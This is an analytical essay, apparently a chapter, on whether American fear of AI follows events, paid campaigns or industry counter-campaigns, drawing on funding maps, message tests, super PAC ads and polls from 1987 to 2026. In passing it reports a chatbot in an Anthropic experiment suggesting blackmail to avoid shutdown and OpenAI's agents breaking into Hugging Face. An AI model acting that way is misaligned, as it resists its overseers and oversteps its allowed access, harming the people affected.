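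Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, started the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI systems can evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people who could explain it. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had trouble reaching the public through its own YouTube channel, where its videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. It reached far more people by paying established creators. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

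By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects and was planning to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their posts were about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

The money clearly got these groups an audience, but whether it won agreement is less clear. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship and still told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

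Creators also have a reason to choose the most frightening details even without being paid by a campaign, because YouTube rewards it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

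Street protests have stayed small. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In March 2026, the founder of its American branch, Holly Elmore, spoke at a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By comparison, more than a hundred residents attended one council meeting about a data center in Monterey Park.

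On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". But Transformer found that people in AI safety quickly denounced the attack, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Instagram comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that some hostility toward AI executives exists among people the safety groups have never organized.

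People in the field also disagree about whether to build a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warned that advocates wouldn't be able to control one. He thinks their best assets are the credibility of experts and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and he worries that a popular movement would drop extinction in favor of whatever issues attract more supporters. The Center for AI Safety ran into a version of this problem when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

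### Testing the messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which warnings move people to act. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

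The message test used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The forced choice matters because people who rate messages one at a time tend to call everything important. Each message came up about 3.3 times per respondent (15 × 4 ÷ 18) and about 3,500 times in all. In the simplest scoring method, the researcher subtracts a message's "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divides the result by the number of times it appeared. A message with equal numbers of both scores zero.

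Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth out of six.

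The method can only rank the messages against one another. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded every respondent to sign a petition, or if none had persuaded anybody. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it. Picking a message in an online survey also doesn't show that a respondent would call a member of Congress. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

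So the test suggests only that Americans find warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about work and children. This is consistent with the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it, because a message can change what people believe about a danger and still be less compelling than one about their children.

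Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that three years of prominent statements about extinction had not produced mass mobilization. Google searches for "AI extinction", they write, stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The team had a reason to call the old strategy a failure, since they were proposing a new one. But they share the fear of extinction, and people who wanted credit for public alarm would have written that the warnings had worked.

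They propose talking about jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce the larger risks. In Joel Best's terms, the campaigners would keep their prescription and change the grounds. The plan involves no lying, because the team thinks harm to workers and children is real. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine may make such deaths seem more common than they are. It is troubling that they then call vivid stories of present harm useful to campaigners "regardless of how common they may be". The missing-children campaign of the 1980s similarly used the murder of Adam Walsh to represent a statistic made up mostly of other kinds of cases.

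This is good evidence that the interest-group model describes what the campaigners intend, but much weaker evidence of what they have achieved. Workers were anxious about automation, and parents about screens, before Seismic tested any messages, and its team chose those themes because of that existing anxiety.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Fortune reported that she had documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. At the time, she estimated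 the funding at more than $1 billion.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding, with a total of $2.879 billion.

| Part of the estimate | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | about $2.034 billion | 71 percent |
| All other funders | about $845 million | 29 percent |
| Total | $2.879 billion | 100 percent |
| Left out of the total | $868.4 million | equal to a further 30 percent |

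The total combines grants already paid, transfers between organizations, and commitments projected for 2026. Grants already paid may have funded reports or campaigns that people have seen. A commitment not yet paid cannot have frightened anyone so far, although a group may be able to hire because it expects the money. Transfers can be counted twice. If a foundation gives $10 million to a grantmaker, which passes $9 million on to a research institute, adding the two payments gives $19 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million.

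Counting all of the excluded $868.4 million would instead raise the total to about $3.75 billion, so the estimate depends a good deal on what is included. The Bull Moose Project, another critic of AI safety groups, says in a report that the network around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and has $37.8 billion more in public pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s story about that report deceptive. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on malaria, farm animals and scientific research, so the $5.9 billion figure, twice Weiss-Blatt's, may well include money that has nothing to do with AI.

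Even allowing generously for double counting, her map shows a field that can employ hundreds of people for years, publish quickly when something happens, and supply an expert to any reporter or legislator who asks. It also shows that the funding is concentrated. If one funder supplies 71 percent of the money, many organizations that look independent have a reason to avoid annoying the same few program officers. This capacity and concentration make agreement among these groups weaker evidence of danger, for the reasons that applied to the open letters.

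Weiss-Blatt's total can't show that the money changed public opinion. Most of the early grants went to researchers, institutes and fellowships, which the public seldom hears from. The Future of Life Institute's planned spending on creators, $1.2 million a year, is about 0.04 percent of the total. Other groups also spend money to reach the public, so the real share is higher, but a sum that includes laboratory salaries is a poor measure of persuasion. Sacks needs different evidence, such as a finding that distrust grew faster where people saw paid videos than where they didn't. Online advertisers can test this by running ads in randomly chosen regions, but no one on either side appears to have published such a test.

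Some of the spending has an indirect effect that video view counts would miss. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such an investigation can worry people who have never watched a ControlAI video. But the break-in did happen, and OpenAI itself disclosed it.

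Stan adds that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies going public. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Critics who call the safety groups enemies of the industry and critics who call them its instrument can both find support in the accounts. The donors have a conflict of interest, because they stand to gain from the growth of the technology whose dangers they pay people to study, but that doesn't readily explain why they would invent a fear of it.

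### The Stanford Review's investigation

At the end of October 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a bolder accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claims to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article describes the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

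The dates suggest a connection between the attack's disclosure and the events that followed. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 21. On July 23, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. The employees' letter followed on July 28, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

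Two days is very little time to write a bill, so somebody had probably prepared some of the text beforehand. Campaigners and congressional staff routinely do this, as the interest-group model predicts. "Premeditated" is fair if it means that organized people were ready to use an incident, but not if it means that they arranged the alarm, because the incident came from OpenAI's own agents and Wang accepts that it happened.

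Most of the remaining evidence is biographical. Both congressmen had taken donations from Anthropic. But in January 2023, two months before Anthropic released its first chatbot, Lieu had already written in the *New York Times* that AI frightened him. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. He was also a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but he joined Longview in 2024, two years after the fund collapsed. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress.

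Links like these establish that the people involved know one another and share some beliefs, but they are very easy to find. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987 and later became one of the main early donors to Yudkowsky's institute, so the same method would also place the Review in the network. Messages in which the organizers planned to exaggerate would be much better evidence, but Wang's case rests on personal ties and donations.

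The AI developer Ben Goertzel makes a more careful version of the argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Coxon announced his departure on September 8 in a thread that warned of superintelligence and drew more than 170 million views. Goertzel argues that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its network helped him get attention. Many reports had instead described a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. Still, Coxon's fear seems heartfelt to Goertzel, who says Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested.

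If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence about AI than it first appeared, because what Coxon saw inside the labs didn't change his mind. He had still seen inside them, and he made a sacrifice by resigning. The size of the audience is also hard to explain by organization alone, since groups in the same network had been paying for audiences of one or two million.

### What the funders and advocates reply

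Coefficient Giving declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn didn't respond. In 2025 the foundation told Fortune that it supports work on AI's benefits as well as its risks. That statement addresses the charge that it is hostile to technology, but not the charge of concentrated influence.

In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested that some AI safety groups were acting in their own interest or for hidden billionaires. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). OpenAI had also subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. A company may legitimately ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit is funding its critics, but a small nonprofit that has to hire a lawyer to respond will feel pressured whatever the company intended.

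Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He sees the opposite danger, that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, criticizes both camps. She says the large sums being spent have polarized the subject, so that policymakers embrace or reject AI safety as a whole, and AI's effects on civil rights get less attention than they need.

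### The campaign against the alarm

Sacks himself now backs Innovation Council Action, which plans to spend at least $100 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group will score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose. Build American AI, an offshoot of the industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, campaigns for data centers. It also buys advertisements for the industry's legislative program and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group's director, Nathan Leamer, told the *New York Post* that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing "AI doomerism".

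After Coxon's resignation, attacks on safety advocates increased sharply on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the evaluation group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine predated the resignation and spiked right after it.

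Johnston concludes that a network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated much of the discussion. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. He also finds that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, and that some posts came from left-wing commentators who think safety fears are industry hype. He grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too.

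Johnston's method has some of the weaknesses of the Stanford Review's. He looked for accounts that were already pushing the narrative, so his collection can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A coordinated campaign could produce a spike after a huge news story, but so could a lot of annoyed people reading the same thread. Johnston is also not a neutral party, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises and that received one of OpenAI's subpoenas.

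Two of his earlier reports contain stronger evidence. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) describes how more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China in January 2026. Johnston found their posts suspiciously similar. People who merely agree don't usually choose the same wording, although they may copy it. In April an advocate at Encode received an interview request from one "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter at a site called The Wire by Acutus. Searches found no such reporter. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes a site full of AI-generated articles, some of them attacking critics of the industry, and traces links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future. Any claim about who paid for the site is an inference, but using an invented journalist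 is astroturfing.

ControlAI's sponsorships look different from this, because viewers could find out that ControlAI had sponsored *SciShow*. The difference would be smaller for a creator who took a fellowship in the spring and posted about AI in the summer without mentioning the fellowship.

This makes "AI panic" itself a claim promoted by claims-makers, and it fits Best's three headings well. The grounds are that a rich network has manufactured the public's fear. The warrant is that America will lose the AI race to China if it gives in to that fear. The prescription is a single light set of federal rules in place of state laws. The campaign also has a folk devil, the effective altruist. The Foundation for Freedom Online adds former disinformation researchers to the culprits, accusing them of moving into AI safety after helping to censor social media. It also mentions that METR's chief executive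 has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI systems accurately.

Sociologists invented the concept of moral panic partly to defend people who couldn't easily defend themselves, such as teenagers on scooters. In the debate about AI, investors, a president's former adviser and a company's political fund use it to protect a very rich industry from regulation. That doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who thinks Coefficient Giving's grants discredit a warning about AI should apply the same standard to reassurances from Leading the Future.

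### Advertisements that leave out AI

Both sides put most of their election money into super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited donations and spend them independently of the candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, examines more than 300 online video campaigns and traces the money behind them.

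| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes rules that would "constrain" innovation | Wants safety rules for AI |
| Main donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Money from them | $125 million | $40 million |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big ($20 million) | Jobs and Democracy ($15.4 million) |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission ($20 million) | Defending Our Values ($7.9 million) |

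Leading the Future funded an ad telling Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another telling Republicans in Texas that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". The safety side also funded two ads in Texas with opposite messages about Trump, one for a Republican and one for a Democrat. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

As early as February, NBC News found the groups advertising about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care. The Texas Tribune (2026) described AI-funded ads in that state that never mentioned the technology. Newstimes (2026) reported in June that the two networks had also mostly stayed out of each other's races. The big exception was in Manhattan, where they fought over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records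 that they spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

The money on both sides can be hard to trace. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, yet Public First Action passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Both can be true if the condition covered only part of the money or if other donors paid for the campaigning. A restricted gift also frees other money for elections. On the industry's side, a complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of sending over 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, which hides the final recipients.

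By late October the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a late surge on the safety side. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the post-election totals at $27.9 million from industry-side committees and $44.4 million from committees that wanted tighter control. The second figure includes populist groups that received money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors and care more about who controls AI than about extinction. Leading the Future had raised far more than it spent on candidates, so the industry was outspent partly by choice.

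The results are weak evidence of whether the campaigns persuaded voters. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The populist groups opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. But most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Public First's record provides a rough check, because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which party explains better than the spending does.

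Ads about immigration can't make people more or less afraid of AI, so the tens of millions of dollars spent on them are relevant to who influences Congress but mostly irrelevant to who alarmed the public.

The ads are also weak evidence of what the donors privately believe. If distrust of AI were shallow and the product of paid campaigns, as Sacks claimed, the industry could have tried to talk voters out of it, and it had the money to try. Its strategists chose to talk about Trump instead. With $125 million and good polling, they behaved as if the distrust was real and arguing against it would lose them votes. The evidence is weak because the cryptocurrency industry used the same tactic in 2024, and the safety side also avoided talking about AI.

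## Opinion polls from 2015 to 2026: what did public concern follow?

David Sacks says that campaigners manufactured the public's distrust of AI. If he is right, Americans should have been much less worried before the campaigns began. Old polls offer a rough check, but most pollsters have asked about AI once and then changed the question. Our World in Data calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare.

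### The longest series

In 1987, thirteen years before Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded his institute, the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good. Thirty-nine percent said more harm, 20 percent said more good, and 29 percent expected equal amounts. Monmouth University asked the question again in 2015 and early 2023. In the 2023 poll, 41 percent expected more harm and only 9 percent more good, according to The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent expected more harm and 9 percent more good when asked a very similar question in May 2026.

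The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was the same in 2026 as in 1987, while the share who expected more good than harm shrank. The comparison is loose, since the pollsters used different methods and most people in 1987 can't have known much about AI. But hardly anyone was campaigning against AI in 1987, so a good deal of the pessimism about it must have sources other than campaigning, perhaps including films such as *The Terminator* (1984).

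Fear of extinction is also older than the open letters of 2023. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Monmouth University (2023) found 55 percent in a poll released that February, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch and five weeks before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. With only two polls, eight years apart, we can't tell whether worry rose gradually or only after ChatGPT launched.

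The other long series began later. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a question about AI in daily life that Pew first asked in 2021. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) measured concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) repeated the question. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked workers since 2023 whether AI might make their jobs obsolete. The table gives the percentages, which are for the United States except in the last row.

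| Pollster | Answer counted | Percentage by date |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | At least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44 (2015), 55 (early 2023) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 (April 2023), 43 (November 2023), 36 (December 2024), 37 (March 2025), 43 (June 2025), 45 (April 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 (2021), 38 (2022), 52 (2023), 51 (2024), 50 (2025), 52 (2026) |
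| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40 (2023), 31 (2025), 39 (2026) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34 (December 2024), 40 (March 2025), 41 (April 2025), 47 (June 2025), 46 (April 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24 (May 2023), 21 (April 2025), 30 (March 2026) |
| YouGov, Britain | AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 5 (2016), 7 (February 2022), 17 (mid-2023) |

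### After the letters

Pew recorded the biggest jump between two readings, from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Both open letters and GPT-4 came out in that interval, and most people first tried or heard about ChatGPT in those months. Pew asked about daily life, which the letters hardly discussed, so the technology seems a likelier cause, though the dates alone can't prove it.

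YouGov's question about the end of the human race is a better test of the letters' effect. On April 3, 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, 46 percent of Americans were concerned. The figure was 43 percent on November 20, after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit, and 36 percent by December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov has no reading from just before the pause letter, so the letter may have raised concern before the April 3 poll, but any such rise didn't last.

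The evidence of an effect is better in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a survey taken shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement, in which Britons picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing AI had risen from 7 to 17 percent in fifteen months, while no other cause gained. The share who wanted the government to plan for threats from AI rose from 44 to 64 percent over about a year. However, ChatGPT came out in the same period. Many more people also still chose nuclear war (55 percent) than AI. Asked what AI first brought to mind, 52 percent of Britons named everyday matters such as jobs, and 17 percent named an apocalypse.

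The pause letter seems to have had little effect on Americans' general opinion of AI. Shortly before the letter, Monmouth found that 41 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and Gallup found 40 percent after it. Gallup's figure then fell to 31 percent by 2025, although the safety groups were well funded throughout.

### How the question changes the answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American polls from 2026 that selected respondents at random. In every poll, more respondents were negative than positive about AI, but the percentages varied a lot.

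| Pollster | Middle answer offered? | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Yes | 39% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | Yes | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | No | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | No | 57% | 42% |

People who see both good and bad in AI choose the middle answer when a pollster offers one and otherwise have to take a side. That is why Ipsos found about four times as many optimists in October as Pew had in June. For the same reason, the 57 percent who told Ipsos that AI was bad for society (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026) doesn't show that the public had become more negative since Gallup found 39 percent in May. Only 17 percent told Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad".

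Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary even more. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In April, only 45 percent had told YouGov they were concerned that it "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18 percent chose it, while only 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving these people out of both polls shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 20. Events in the five months between the polls may explain some of the remaining gap, but so may the wording, since "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause".

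People can also be concerned about a danger without expecting it. A parent can worry about kidnappers while knowing that kidnapping is very rare. But answers to questions about likelihood are hard to interpret too. When YouGov asked Americans about nine ways humanity might end, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 62 percent for an act of God and 25 percent for an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public will say this about aliens, a similar share saying it about AI would be weak evidence of a considered belief.

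Earlier questions in a survey can also raise the level of concern people report. In 2026, YouGov asked about the end of the human race after asking about deepfakes, harmful weapons, and whether to trust AI with deadly force. It is therefore risky to conclude much from the similarity between the 2023 and 2026 results, which were 46 and 45 percent.

Poll sponsors have their own reasons to choose certain words. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects excellent safeguards could agree with that. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette that defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion.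 Given this definition, 58 percent of voters opposed building such AI. The definition is fair, but many respondents may have formed their opinion while reading it.

Wording can hide concern as well. Pew asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer but might also kill everyone could reasonably answer "equally concerned and excited", and Pew would not count that person as more concerned than excited.

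Some questions are less sensitive to wording. In 2023 YouGov randomly varied the introduction to a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 58 percent with no introduction, 61 percent with an argument for the pause, and 60 percent with arguments on both sides. Support for slowing AI down appears in nearly every poll on the subject. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both found that more Americans want to slow AI than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.

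### Worried, but about other things first

Very few of the people who worry about AI treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken for the magazine The Argument around the start of June 2026. Of those polled, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

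By subtraction, only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. So about a third of the voters who ranked AI highly expected extinction, not much more than the 27 percent of all voters who did. Rounding makes that fraction imprecise, but most voters who ranked AI highly seem to care about something other than extinction.

Other polls also found that AI was a low priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. Bores would surely have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. After the November election, the Republican firm Cygnal found that AI had driven 1 percent of votes, the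 lowest of all the options.

Europeans don't seem very different. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Extinction also came last of the six AI themes in Seismic's later message test.

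Opponents of data centers still won 40 of 41 local votes on the day of the same election. People can vote on a ballot measure without giving up anything on other issues, but when asked what drove their vote, they have to weigh AI against prices, health care and Donald Trump. Cygnal's respondents did have views on AI when someone brought it up. According to Mills, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

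Low rankings may also understate concern about AI. A voter who thinks AI will take her job might tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy, and one who blames a data center for his electricity bill might choose the cost of living.

Even allowing for this, the share of people who name AI as the country's top problem is far below the 64 percent who named drugs in 1989. That share could still climb quickly, as it did for drugs, because many people already have a bad opinion of AI that an event or a politician could activate.

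### What came first in 2026

The table sets the year's main events beside the polls. Dates for polls are those of the interviews unless marked as a release.

| 2026 | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| March 19–23 | | Quinnipiac: 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |
| March 31–April 2 | | YouGov: 45% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| April | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public; the Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on online creators | |
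| May 4–11 | | Gallup: 39% say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before |
| June | The US government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days | |
| June 22–28 | | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish their letter on slowing automated AI research | |
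| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that draws more than 170 million views | |
| September 12–14 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown; Trump calls the danger a hoax | |
| September 18–21 | | YouGov: 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| September 30 (release) | | Quinnipiac: 53% expect more harm than good; 73% concerned about human survival |
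| October 8 (release) | | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| October 9–13 | | Ipsos: 57% call AI bad for society |

Gallup recorded a clear rise, but the disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation can't have caused it, because Gallup's interviewing ended ten weeks before the first and four months before the second. Opinion had begun to turn even earlier. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025 and was about the same in April 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to harm education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026.

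Executives' warnings may explain part of the 2025 increase. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nearly six in ten people in Britain agree, according to King's College London. But in the United States, YouGov's figure had already reached 41 percent in April, before his prediction. Paid videos are unlikely to have caused such an early increase, because most of the spending on creators came later.

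Quinnipiac asked the same question about daily life in March and September 2026, before and after the summer's intrusion, employees' letter, resignation and essay by Amodei. The share expecting more harm went from 55 to 53 percent. The change is probably sampling noise, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigners, or even dramatic news, can easily alarm the public.

Fear of extinction may have responded more than expectations about daily life. Quinnipiac's most prominent finding, 73 percent, is a single figure and can't show a rise, but YouGov's results can be compared over time. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the September 2026 figures at 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Nearly all of the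 gap is therefore new, and it comes from increased concern among liberals.

A comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't show when liberals changed their minds, but other polls suggest that the parties had begun to diverge before the summer. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50 and 51 percent, in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, according to Roser, Pew's figures were 49 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 51 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm society. The gap therefore opened before Trump called the danger a hoax, though the September figures in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggest that he may have widened it.

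The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A newer cause of concern is distrust of those supervising AI, which makes its dangers look worse. By February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI well, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

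None of the three models predicts this pattern. The elite-engineered model comes closest, since party leaders seem to influence which voters worry. But that model describes leaders who spread fear, and Republican leaders were trying to calm it. The interest-group model would fit only if campaigns had reached mainly liberals, but the groups that want AI safety rules have deliberately backed candidates in both parties.

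### How well the objectivist account does

AI's abilities have grown every year since 2022, but public concern has not. YouGov's measure of extinction fears fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, and Pew's measure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023. These results contradict the simplest version of the objectivist account, in which concern rises as AI's abilities grow.

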